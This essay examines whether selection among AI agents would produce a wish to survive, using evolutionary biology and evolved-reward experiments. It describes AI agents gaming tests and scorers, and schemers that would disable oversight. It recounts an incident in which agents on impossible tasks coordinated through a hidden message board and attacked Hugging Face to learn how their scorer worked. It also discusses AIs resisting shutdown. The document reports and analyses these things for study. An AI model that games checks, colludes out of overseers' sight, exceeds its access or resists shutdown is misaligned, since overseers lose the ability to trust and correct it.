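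Agents that value power or survival can also be impatient. In the discussion under Berglas's post, a commenter compares a paperclip maximizer that values one paperclip today as much as two in a hundred years with a power-hungry AI that values a 25% chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50% chance tomorrow. The commenter guesses that the paperclip maximizer would tend to win. Similarly, an agent could value its existence today very highly but care so little about next month that it never makes a backup.

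Other goals can't wait because the chance to achieve them passes. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because somebody dies of it every 3.5 seconds. An agent that cares about those particular people can't save them later, however many resources it has gathered by then. The agents in Bostrom's argument may be in the same position, since one that wants every day of its life to include music or friendship can't put it all off until the end. These agents have to keep spending resources on their goals, so selection does work against their values.

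Some goals require an agent to end its own existence. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2. It would shut down at the first opportunity, and selection would remove its values from the population. Other goals might require self-sacrifice only much later. One commenter on Berglas's post imagines a paperclip maximizer that has used up all the matter within reach except its own hardware. It would then have a reason to turn itself into paperclips, while an agent that valued its existence would refuse. Until then, the two agents could have behaved identically, so selection would not have favored either one.

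The last kind of failure comes from limited ability, because an agent protects itself as a means to its goal only if it can see that survival serves that goal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues discuss a related limit, describing an agent with so many available actions that it will almost certainly never discover the two that lead to particular end states. An optimal agent would have more power in the part of the world containing those end states, but the limited agent has more power in practice in a part with fewer options that it knows how to reach.

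A direct wish to exist could help such agents, because they would not have to work out why survival serves their other goals. Suppose each agent meets one deadly threat per period. A theorem prover fails 2% of the time to see that the threat would stop it from proving theorems, and is destroyed. An agent that wants to exist always responds and survives. If the two types are otherwise equal, those that want to exist are about 7.5 times as numerous as the theorem provers after 100 periods. If cleverer theorem provers overlook only one threat in 10,000, the advantage after 100 periods is about 1%.

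Selection therefore shapes final values most strongly when agents are simple, like the ones in the experiments with evolved reward functions. If a wish to exist spread among simple agents, their more capable descendants could keep it even if they no longer needed it, because selection wouldn't remove it unless it made them less likely to survive or reproduce.

### Several motives for the same behavior

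AI developers face a version of this problem when they train an AI by rewarding its actions. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris described it in 2025 in their behavioral selection model, and a follow-up post by one of them, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. The model treats an AI's motives as cognitive patterns that drive its actions. During training, some patterns lead to actions that help those patterns keep their influence on the deployed AI. The model predicts that patterns which do this well are more likely to drive the AI's actions after training.

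Three kinds of pattern do well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long run, and seek influence in deployment because it will give them the power to get it.
- *Kludges* want an assortment of things that went with selection in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

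A fitness-seeker values continued influence for its own sake, a schemer values it as a means to other goals, and a kludge has only proxy values. A reader of *There is only one goal or drive* gives an example of a proxy. An AI gets more computing power and better upgrades by satisfying its developers, so it might end up wanting to satisfy them without caring about the upgrades.

If one behavior earns the most reward in training, all three kinds would behave that way. For instance, they would all exploit a faulty test whenever they could do so without being penalized. Rewarding behavior can't separate them, so in Mallen and Shlegeris's model the outcome depends on each motive's prior likelihood, meaning how likely it was to arise before selection acted.

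As a made-up example, suppose training could produce any of 1,000 equally likely patterns, of which 900 perform badly, 95 are successful kludges, four are fitness-seekers and one is a schemer. Selection eliminates the 900 and leaves the others in the ratio 95 to 4 to 1. Nobody knows the real proportions, and with different starting numbers, schemers could be the most common survivors.

In the thought experiment, the random assignment of values sets the prior probability of each value. If one agent in a thousand starts out wanting to exist for its own sake, and the others protect themselves just as well as a means to other goals, the expected proportion after any number of periods is still one in a thousand. Anyone who expects survivors to have this final value must show either that it was common at the start or that agents with other values behaved in ways that made them less likely to survive.

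Motives that look alike in training can lead to very different behavior afterward. According to the follow-up post, a schemer would probably try to disable oversight or influence the training of later models, because deployment offers it more power than training did. A kludge that cheats on tests has no such plan and is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

The post also describes what the model omits. An AI may change its motives by reflecting on them, which the author thinks might matter more than anything else. Culture could matter too. Much of what people want comes from cultural evolution rather than from selection in their distant ancestors' environment, and the author expects something similar among AIs once they can stay coherent for long periods, remember what they have done and communicate better with each other.

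## Would the survivors value themselves, their copies or their lineage?

An agent that wants to keep existing has to count something as itself. People seldom have to think about this, because a person's body and memories begin and end together, but the parts of a software agent can begin and end separately. Suppose a company runs an accounting agent on 300 servers from one stored file, with different clients on each server, and replaces the file with an improved version every spring. If one server shuts down, the agent might have died, lost a three-hundredth of itself, or lost nothing it cared about, depending on what it counts as itself.

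At least five things could be the "self" that such an agent values:

- *The running instance* is one process together with its memory of what it has done. It dies when the process stops and nobody can restore the memory.
- *The stored weights* are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. They survive any number of shutdowns and die when somebody deletes the last file.
- *The set of copies* is every instance running from the same weights. It dies when the last one stops for good.
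- *The line of successors* includes the later versions that retraining or redesign produces. It dies when a version has no successor, and it can outlast every number in the original file.
- *The design or persona* is a pattern that different weights can produce, such as a program's structure or a character with a name and a manner of speaking. It dies when no system produces it any more, though someone might revive it from a written description.

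Selection can act on any of these that meets Lewontin's conditions. Today's large language models mostly persist as lines of successors. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) calls this "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update the models, and improvements carry over into the next version, but the models don't reproduce independently. The agents in the thought experiment do reproduce, so selection could act on any of the five.

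### Why selection doesn't maximize survival

Sockeye salmon stop eating when they leave the sea, swim upriver, spawn once and die within weeks. A fish that saved energy for a second spawning would probably not survive the journey to the ocean and back, so the fish that put all their energy into one spawning left more young.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, because surviving a period counts for at most one extra copy. An agent that uses all its resources to make two copies and then shuts down has a fitness of 2.0. An agent that makes one copy and has a 90% chance of surviving the period has a fitness of 1.9. If both kinds started in equal numbers, agents of the first kind would outnumber the second by 13 to one after 50 periods, although none of them would survive a full period.

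Ageing has a related explanation, which the biologists Peter Medawar and George Williams worked out in the 1950s. Suppose predators and accidents kill 20% of a species' adults every year, whatever their age. Only about 11% are still alive after ten years, so a gene that causes a fatal illness at that point harms few of its carriers. If it also helps young adults have more offspring, it can spread. Similarly, if AI agents usually run for an hour before somebody stops them, selection would do very little to remove a value that ruins its carriers after a month of continuous running.

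Worker ants are a harder case, since in many species they never reproduce. Darwin saw sterile workers as a serious difficulty for his theory, because a sterile insect can't pass on the traits that make it a good worker. Its relatives can still pass them on, though. Biologists often explain this from the gene's-eye view, which Richard Dawkins popularized in the 1970s. They count copies of a gene in the next generation, whichever bodies those copies are in. A gene that leads workers to give up reproducing can spread if their work lets the queen raise enough extra offspring that carry it. For AI agents, the counterpart of the gene is whatever gets copied accurately, which could be the weights or a particular value that the weights produce.

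### Hamilton's rule

Biologists call behavior altruistic if it lowers the fitness of the one who acts and raises the fitness of others. The word implies nothing about motives, so an ant can be altruistic without wishing anyone well. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton gave the condition under which altruistic behavior spreads:

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the actor gives up, b is the fitness others gain, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose an instance gives up one expected copy so that others gain 1.2 copies in total. If the others are exact copies of it, and they all compete with agents of different kinds, r is 1 and selection favors the sacrifice, because 1.2 is greater than 1. If r is 0.5, as it is between human full siblings, the gain counts for only 0.6 and selection works against the sacrifice.

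It is easy to mistake relatedness for the fraction of code that two agents have in common. What matters is how much likelier the recipient is than an average competitor to carry the value that leads to the sacrifice:

r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Let p be the share of the competing population that has the value, and q the share of the help that reaches agents with the value. Suppose 1,000 agents would each have a fitness of 2 if nobody made sacrifices. Of these, 200 have the value, so p is 20%. The value leads each of them to give up one copy so that others gain 1.2.

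| Share of the help reaching agents with the value | Relatedness | Value's share in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 21.6% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 16.9% |
| 20% | 0 | 12.2% |

The population grows to 2,040 in all three cases, compared with 2,000 without the sacrifice. But the value that motivates the sacrifice spreads only in the first case. In the last, the help goes to agents at random, and those without the value receive most of it.

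Selection would turn against the sacrifice if impostors posing as copies collected more than about 13% of the help. Software agents may be better than ants at spotting impostors because one agent could compare another's weights with its own, but only if the other agent allowed it.

Relatedness can also change with how common the value is, even if the agents themselves stay the same. If 60% of the help always reaches agents with the value, r is 0.5 when 20% of the population has the value and zero when 60% does.

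An instance that shuts down so that others can start more copies helps its lineage only if those copies take servers from agents with other values or fill unused servers. Suppose the accounting company can't rent more than its 300 servers. If one instance shuts down and the others use its savings to start more copies, these can only replace other copies of the same agent. There are still 300 copies, and they have gained nothing on the agents that rival companies run.

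Two instances with the same weights may not be worth the same. One that has worked for a month might have learned enough to pay for three more copies over the rest of its run, while a fresh instance can expect to pay for only one. Shutting down the experienced instance to save two fresh ones would then lose three expected copies to save two. Biologists call this expected future contribution reproductive value, and it usually changes with age.

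### Identical weights in different situations

Instances with the same weights can still work against each other. If a buyer and a seller each hire an instance of the same model, one will try to lower the price and the other to raise it. Whether selection can act on the difference in their instructions depends on what gets copied. If every new instance starts from the weights alone, selection acts on how those weights respond to whatever instructions they receive. If agents copy themselves together with their instructions and memories, these are heritable too, and two agents with the same weights can be rivals.

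*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a large group of near-identical agents in these circumstances. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into a program through a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mostly to try to learn how the automated scorer worked.

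According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared discoveries freely, and the agent that started the board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. They also got in each other's way. One agent found that somebody had changed its files after it had told the others to wait, and in its reasoning it blamed someone "reckless or malign". Another accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

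Evolution has turned groups into single individuals before, as when single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Rainey explains that the parts of such an individual lose much of their independence and come to share a reproductive fate, and that closely related parts need a mechanism that regulates a common life cycle for this to happen. Close relatedness alone isn't enough. For example, some cancers that spread between dogs or between Tasmanian devils descend from an animal's own cells, but now evolve as separate lineages that harm their hosts. The agents on the message board had a common origin and often a common purpose, but each had its own task to pass.

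### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of them risked failing that task to help the others. In the clearest cases, agents left scripts that would report on the scorer to the message board. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down, so the agent could learn nothing from its own report, and a faulty script could make it fail. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one agent reasoned that it would never see the result but that leaving the script would be altruistic.

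Other agents agreed to disable the program they were supposed to break into, to test whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail. One coordinator approved such a test on condition that the agent accept "permadeath". A different agent promised to run a test, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the information would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent seems to have run the test, but the investigators couldn't confirm this.

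A third agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left. Others urged it on, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It and several other volunteers had already seen their answers in a way they expected the scorer to penalize, which makes their sacrifices look much smaller. If an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each, it gives up 0.01 expected passes and the others gain 1 in total. With these numbers, Hamilton's rule would favor the experiment at any relatedness above 0.01.

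At least one agent declined when the risk to its own task was higher. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts prepared a more ambitious one for its own submission, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and put the chance that the script would be of any use at less than 5%.

These cases show that instances of current models can write out reasons for giving up their own success and act on them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. But the cases aren't evidence that selection had favored helping kin. The benefit in the example above is measured in passes rather than in copies, as Hamilton's rule requires, and OpenAI decided how many instances to run. Nothing in the incident allowed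 helpful agents to leave more descendants than selfish ones. A test for kin preference would have to compare what agents gave up for instances of their own model with what they gave up for instances of other models.

Training is a more likely source. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose. In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reported three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University who studies cooperation. Models trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure, models may imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or training may have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result. Rubin stresses that all three are hypotheses. Giving in to pressure could explain the agent that tried to delay, but it doesn't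 obviously explain those that left scripts behind with little prompting.

The third explanation comes closest to Hamilton's. If training rewards a team whose members all run on the same weights, and then adjusts those weights, an instance can sacrifice its own success for the team's without losing anything that training would have preserved. The people who design the reward would be doing the selecting, with the team as the unit of selection.

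The evidence about motives is also weak. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Those agents labeled the apparent motives of 100 participants that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail. According to the labels, 97 participants were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. So even in the attack, most agents seem to have been pursuing something useful for their own task.

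### What each kind of copying would favor

What selection would lead an agent to protect depends on what competes and gets copied:

| What gets copied or kept | What selection favors protecting | What an agent could give up |
|---|---|---|
| An instance with its memory | That process and its memory | Other instances of the same model |
| Stored weights | The last few copies of the file | Any one running process |
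| A set of copies | Their number, and their spread over many places | An instance whose loss brings a larger gain elsewhere |
| A line of successors | The number and quality of the successors | The present version |
| A design or persona | Whatever leads others to adopt it | The weights it currently runs on |

Suppose a company starts and stops instances of a model as demand changes, and no instance's memory passes to the next. A tendency to resist shutdown would have to come from the weights, so every instance would have it, and it would waste server time. If the waste lowered the model's growth factor from 1.10 to 1.08 per period, a rival model whose instances stopped on request would be about six times as common after 100 periods. Selection would favor indifference to the shutdown of a single instance. The same model could still protect its weights from deletion, and a test that threatens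 only a single instance wouldn't reveal this.

An agent that copies itself along with its memories has more to lose when an instance is stopped. If experience makes it more productive, selection favors protecting experienced instances, or at least saving their memories often. An instance with a recent backup can be stopped with very little loss.

For a set of copies, location can matter more than the fate of any one member. If ten copies share a data center that has a 5% chance of burning down each period, they have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 periods. If they ran in ten data centers with independent risks and replaced any copy they lost, they would almost certainly last. Their indifference to a single shutdown should disappear when only one copy remains, because losing it would end the set. Selection can produce this exception only if some sets have been reduced to one copy and those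 that failed to protect it died out.

Selection among lines of successors could favor agents that willingly let better versions replace them, because this selection depends on how fast a line grows in the long run. But the willingness spreads only if the successors inherit it. If an agent hands its servers to a better version with different values, its line continues without its values.

A persona can spread without any loyalty to the model that runs it. If people paste a description of a likable character into one new model after another, selection favors the traits that make people copy it, even if the older models are deleted.

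As with self-protection, several final values could produce the same behavior. An agent might accept shutdown because it cares about its other copies, or because it wants a task finished and knows that another instance will finish it.

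## Why might selection produce proxy values instead of a wish to survive?

Animals mostly want food, warmth, sex and company rather than survival and descendants, even though all their ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. Many people dread death, but few want as many descendants as possible, and plenty use contraception so that they can have sex without having children.

These wants are proxy values. A proxy value is a final value for something that correlated with survival or copying in the environment where selection took place. A fox, for example, wants rabbits for their own sake. It doesn't know that eating rabbits helps it raise cubs, but past foxes that wanted rabbits raised more cubs than those that didn't. AI agents under selection could end up with similar values. An agent that hated having a low bank balance would tend to have the money to pay for its servers on time, even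 if it never thought about shutdown.

### Why animals don't aim at descendants directly

An animal that aimed at having descendants would need to know what leads to them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) note in *Information, evolution and utility* that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a successful birth only about 2% of the time, and that the chance varies with factors such as the partner's age and health. Mutations can easily make the sexual urge stronger or weaker, but they are far less likely to produce an animal born knowing these probabilities. Similarly, if some people like carrots a little more than others, selection can favor the more useful appetite even if nobody has heard of vitamin A.

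The animal couldn't learn all this from experience either. One that eats a deadly mushroom dies before it can learn to avoid that kind. Births are also too rare for an animal to learn much from them, which the economist Arthur Robson has described as a small-sample problem. A woman who has four children in 20 years eats more than 20,000 meals in that time, and she has no way to tell which meals helped. But she can tell within a second whether a mouthful tastes good.

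The psychologist Donald Campbell called internal judges of this kind *vicarious selectors*, because they stand in for natural selection. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of an animal that bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. If animals had no sense of taste, natural selection could remove the habit of eating such berries only by killing the animals that had it. The bitter taste lets the animal reject the berry and live.

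A vicarious selector can be very simple. When a swimming bacterium senses that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, it keeps changing direction until it is headed the right way. More elaborate animals have layers of selectors, which Campbell described as a nested hierarchy. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether. Each layer produces errors, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous. Selection removes animals that keep making the same mistake, so over time the later layers come to correct many of the earlier layers' errors.

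### When a taste helps and when it harms

Samuelson and Swinkels turned this reasoning into a model. An agent has to accept or reject an option, such as eating some food it has found. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is p if the agent accepts and q if it rejects. The agent doesn't know p or q and has to estimate both from what it can observe.

Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. Accepting the option also brings a satisfaction of y, whatever happens afterward. If y is zero, the agent eats only because it thinks that eating will help it to succeed. If y is positive, it likes eating for its own sake. Writing Δ for the true difference p − q and δ for the agent's estimate of that difference, the agent accepts when

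y + δ > 0

and the value of y that gives it the best chance of success satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

The left side is the average true difference across the cases where the agent is undecided. The equation means that the agent should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for it. If its estimates are already right in those cases, the best y is zero, and a taste for food would only distort its decisions. If it tends to underrate food there, the best y is positive.

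In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the agent judges it perfectly. Its chance of success without the food, q, is always one in three, but the agent doesn't know this, and its estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with no taste for food succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate peaks at 52.5%, when the agent values eating a third as much as success. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time with no taste for food. If it also valued eating a third as much as success, it would eat however dangerous the food was, and its success rate would fall to 50%.

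In this model, a taste makes up for an agent's errors, so its strength needn't reflect how important its object is. Courtship matters a lot for reproduction, but people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need to enjoy courtship too. By contrast, people hardly ever have good evidence that they should stop blinking, and the urge to blink overrides their wishes within seconds.

The best taste for the same food can even differ between situations. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that people find cashews hard to resist in a bowl on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. They suggest that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but were poor at predicting famines. An ancestor who decided against a hunt was therefore probably right, while one who turned down a meal within reach was more likely to be wrong. A strong desire for food that is already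 present corrects that mistake without encouraging reckless hunting.

*The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) later extended this approach to the gap between wanting and enjoying. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring, and Robson and Samuelson argue that this tendency may also solve an evolutionary design problem. What an agent pursues could then differ systematically from what satisfies it once it succeeds.

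The 2006 model depends on the restriction that the agent must use a single rule to turn everything it observes into probabilities. An agent that could use the right rule for each kind of evidence would need no tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the restriction as a stand-in for the fact that no brain comes with accurate expectations about every situation it will meet.

The model also explains less than its examples suggest. Its agents always value success, and an agent that didn't would do worse. Their tastes are in addition to that value, so the model shows why selection would add proxies to a wish for descendants, but not why most animals lack that wish. The most likely reason is that they have no concept of a descendant, and selection can't favor a wish that no brain in the population can form.

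### Experiments in which reward functions evolved

Several researchers have tested what kinds of values selection produces by letting the reward functions of simulated agents evolve. The agents learn by trial and error to do whatever brings them the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning. An agent's reward function represents its final values and stays fixed for its whole life, while its behavior changes as it learns. David Ackley and Michael Littman used an early version of this design in 1991. Their agents inherited an evaluation network, which scored how good the agent's situation was, and learned their behavior from those scores.

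Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) made the most direct comparison between proxies and fitness in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They had agents learn from each of a large number of reward functions and looked for the one whose agents achieved the highest fitness. The search used no population and no starting values. Fitness was the amount of food an agent ate in its lifetime, so the candidates always included a reward for eating and nothing else.

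In their first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. Open boxes closed again after ten steps on average. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. The best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. It gave a reward of 0.7 or 0.3 when the agent had just eaten, depending on the state of the boxes, and 0.1 or 0.2 when the agent was hungry beside a box it had just opened.

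Liking to open boxes was most useful in a version where the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Agents that liked opening boxes practiced during the empty half and were ready when the food arrived. They ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the best eating-only reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. But the proxy could also be too strong. Under some reward functions, agents opened boxes even more often and didn't stop to eat the food.

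The second experiment had a larger effect. A bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only from the same square. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Averaged over 200 runs of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating caught 1.1 worms, and birds that moved at random caught 60.5. The best reward function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird hadn't done recently in the same place. Birds with this reward function caught 408.7 worms.

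The birds rewarded only for eating did so badly because they planned as if what they could currently see was all the relevant information. So they expected to find worms where they had found them before, and got stuck. The size of the improvement from a taste for novelty therefore reflects how serious this planning flaw was, and a better planner would benefit much less. Singh and colleagues say that rewarding fitness alone would be enough for an agent with a long enough life, a stable environment and a learning method that eventually finds the best behavior.

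### Evolution without a judge

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) came closer to the thought experiment, because its agents had random starting values and nobody scored them. Each run began with 50 agents. Each agent's reward function had only two weights, one on eating and one on moving, which started as random numbers close to zero. Eating gave an agent energy, while moving and staying alive used it up. Agents that were old or low on energy were more likely to die, and agents with plenty of energy were more likely to have a child. The child received 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of its reward function. It inherited nothing its parent had learned, so it had to learn how to behave from scratch.

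The researchers ran this world five times, each for about ten million steps and 300 to 400 generations. A liking for food evolved in every run. The weights could range from −10 to 10, and most of the final weights on eating were above 4. The weights on moving were less consistent. In three runs the agents evolved a slight dislike of moving, which saved energy. In the other two they evolved a strong liking for it, which surprised the researchers because moving wastes energy. They suspect that this liking gets newborn agents to explore before they have found any food. As a check, the researchers let the weights mutate without selection, and the weights spread out in all directions.

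Selection also had to be moderately strong to shape the agents' values. In a smaller world, where food was denser and easier to find, the weight on eating stayed only slightly positive and the weight on moving showed no clear pattern. When the researchers doubled the energy needed to stay alive, nine out of ten runs ended in extinction.

An older simulation, *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, also varied the food supply. It compared agents whose neural networks received signals from internal motivations with agents that had no such motivations. When food was very scarce, both populations died out. With an intermediate amount, only the population with motivations survived. With plenty of food, both survived, but the motivated population grew larger.

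In a follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators and gave the agents two more weights, one for seeing prey and one for seeing predators. Each run started with 150 prey and 10 predators, again with weights close to zero. In three of the five standard runs, most prey came to dislike seeing predators, which the researchers interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey came to like seeing them. Those prey also strongly liked seeing one another, and the researchers suggest that staying in groups may have made individual fear unnecessary.

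Prey that liked the sight of predators and prey that disliked it coexisted in every standard run, in different proportions. In the run the researchers analyzed most closely, the population split into two lineages after about five million steps. One stayed in larger groups, while the other kept more to itself and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. They coexisted for millions of steps before the more fearful lineage became the larger one.

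The researchers then replaced the predators with pitfalls, which didn't move and drained 10 units of energy from an agent at each collision. Agents could survive several collisions if they ate enough. In all five runs that avoided extinction, the agents evolved a liking for pitfalls, and in the run the researchers examined in detail, many of them died close to one. Food had collected around the pitfalls, probably because agents ate the food in safer places, so those that approached the pitfalls found more to eat. The survivors had come to value something that only harmed them, because it was usually near something they needed.

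*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* describes simulated creatures that change their own reward functions as they learn. The creatures gave up a behavior that was rewarding at first but eventually harmed them, and they responded appropriately to unfamiliar objects. Such creatures wouldn't need many generations of selection to correct a bad proxy.

None of these experiments tested whether a wish to survive would do better than a proxy such as a liking for food. Singh and colleagues gave every agent a life of fixed length, so survival made no difference. Kanagawa and Doya's agents could die, but their reward functions had no term for staying alive. The results do show that selection can produce useful proxies from random starting points, and that a proxy can do better than a direct reward for fitness when agents learn or plan badly.

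### How far ahead an agent can see

The advantage of a proxy depends partly on an agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it can foresee the results of its actions. Suppose AI agents can buy advertisements, each costing a tenth as much as a copy of the agent. Out of every 100 advertisements, 80 each lead a customer to order one more copy, and the other 20 never lead to an order. The orders come after a delay of one to ten days, with each delay equally common.

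One agent values only copies and buys an advertisement only when it can foresee the order. If it can see h days ahead, it foresees 8h of the 80 orders and spends the equivalent of 0.8h copies on those advertisements, for a net gain of 7.2h copies. The other agent likes advertising for its own sake and buys all 100 advertisements. It gains 80 copies and spends the equivalent of 10, for a net gain of 70 however far ahead it can see.

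| Days the agent can see ahead | Net copies if it values only copies | Net copies if it values advertising | Advantage of valuing advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 70 | 62.8 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 70 | 48.4 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 70 | 34.0 |
| 8 | 57.6 | 70 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 70 | −2.0 |

The proxy helps agents with short horizons a lot, but its advantage shrinks steadily as they see further ahead. At a horizon of ten days it becomes a small handicap, because the agent that values copies can now avoid the 20 useless advertisements, while the agent that likes advertising still buys them.

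AI researchers deliberately give agents proxy goals too. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) describes a method that learns a substitute reward function for an agent with a short horizon. By pursuing the substitute, the agent maximizes the total reward in its original task.

But an agent with a short horizon can sometimes do as well without a new final value. If the agent that values copies kept records, it would notice that 80% of advertisements bring an order. It could then count any advertisement as worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 copies, even when the order lay beyond its horizon, and it would buy all 100. It would gain the same 70 copies as the agent that likes advertising, but it would want the advertisements only as a means. Chess programs do something similar when they stop calculating and estimate how good the position is. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning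 Agents*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, compares this remedy with changing the agent's reward. The remedy works only if the agent can obtain such estimates. A newborn animal has no records, so it has to rely on inherited tastes.

### Would highly capable AIs still need proxies?

Samuelson and Swinkels's result suggests that selection wouldn't give proxy values to agents that fully understood how the world works, because such agents would leave more descendants by valuing descendants directly than by also valuing things like food and sex. Software agents would also avoid some of the difficulties that animals face. They could read the records of thousands of deleted agents to find out what had gone wrong, and a new copy could start with everything its predecessor had learned.

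Heylighen argues, though, that no realistic agent could work out the value of every possible outcome, because the number of combinations grows too quickly for any physical computer. If he is right, even very capable AIs will need shortcuts, but they can use a shortcut without valuing it for its own sake. Good chess players know that a queen is usually worth keeping, but they still give it up when they see a forced checkmate. A player who valued queens for their own sake would keep it and might lose the game.

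How far ahead an agent needs to predict also depends on its surroundings. If rivals became more sophisticated and the orders in the advertising example took up to 30 days to arrive, an agent that could predict ten days ahead and kept no records would foresee only a third of them. Its net gain would fall from 72 copies to 24, while the agent that likes advertising would still gain 70. AIs that compete mainly with one another could become much more capable and still predict the results of their actions poorly.

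Proxies may also outlast the conditions that made them useful, because selection against them can be slow. Suppose agents that like advertising and agents that value only copies start in equal numbers, every agent survives, and each gets one chance to advertise per period. With a horizon of five days, the agents that like advertising multiply by 1.70 each period and the others by 1.36, so after ten periods the first type is about nine times as common. Once the horizon reaches ten days, the agents that value only copies multiply slightly faster, by 1.72 against 1.70. Starting from equal numbers, they would need nearly 200 periods to become ten times as common. A population could therefore acquire a proxy quickly while its members were simple and keep it long after they had become capable enough to do without it.

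A wish to survive for its own sake might help only agents of middling ability. It doesn't help an agent that can't tell what threatens its existence, whereas a fear of predators helps as soon as the agent can recognize a predator. More capable agents will usually protect themselves anyway, as a means to their other goals, so the range of ability in which the wish matters could be quite narrow.

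## What can be predicted about the survivors' values?

Predicting which proxy values a population of AI agents would acquire requires knowing a lot about its environment. But almost any agent, whatever it wants, has to decide how much risk to take, how long to wait and how to treat other agents. Those decisions affect how fast it multiplies, so biologists and economists have worked out which attitudes selection favors under particular assumptions.

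### Risk

Suppose agents can follow a safe strategy or a risky one. The safe strategy has a growth factor of 1.05 in every period. The risky one has a growth factor of either 1.5 or 0.7, with equal probability.

If each copy's luck is independent, the risky agents in a large population multiply by about the average of 1.10 each period. Starting from equal numbers, they outnumber the safe agents by about 105 to one after 100 periods. But if all the risky agents share the same luck, a good period and a bad one together multiply their numbers by 1.05, or about 1.025 per period. The safe agents would then typically outnumber them by about 11 to one after 100 periods.

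*A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) shows that selection favors the type with the most expected offspring in a stable environment, but in a fluctuating one it favors agents that are less averse to risks they face independently than to risks they share. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences* (1997), that this may be why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague.

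Robson also found that selection can favor an option that looks worse for the individual. Suppose an agent can choose between the independent gamble above and a shared gamble that yields 1.55 or 0.75 with the same odds. Both outcomes of the shared gamble are better, so any single agent would do better with it on average. But a population that takes it grows by a factor of only about 1.078 per period, compared with 1.10 for the independent gamble, so an agent shaped by selection might turn it down.

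AI agents may share more of their luck than animals do, because copies of one model have the same flaws and may depend on the same cloud provider. With these numbers, the risky strategy still beats the safe one if all copies share their luck in fewer than about 66% of periods.

A mixture can do better than either strategy. Suppose luck is always shared, but each copy independently has a one-in-three chance of gambling. The population then grows by a factor of 1.2 in good periods and 0.93 in bad ones, or about 1.058 per period over the long run. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Copies with the same values and information would make different choices, which would make their lineage grow faster.

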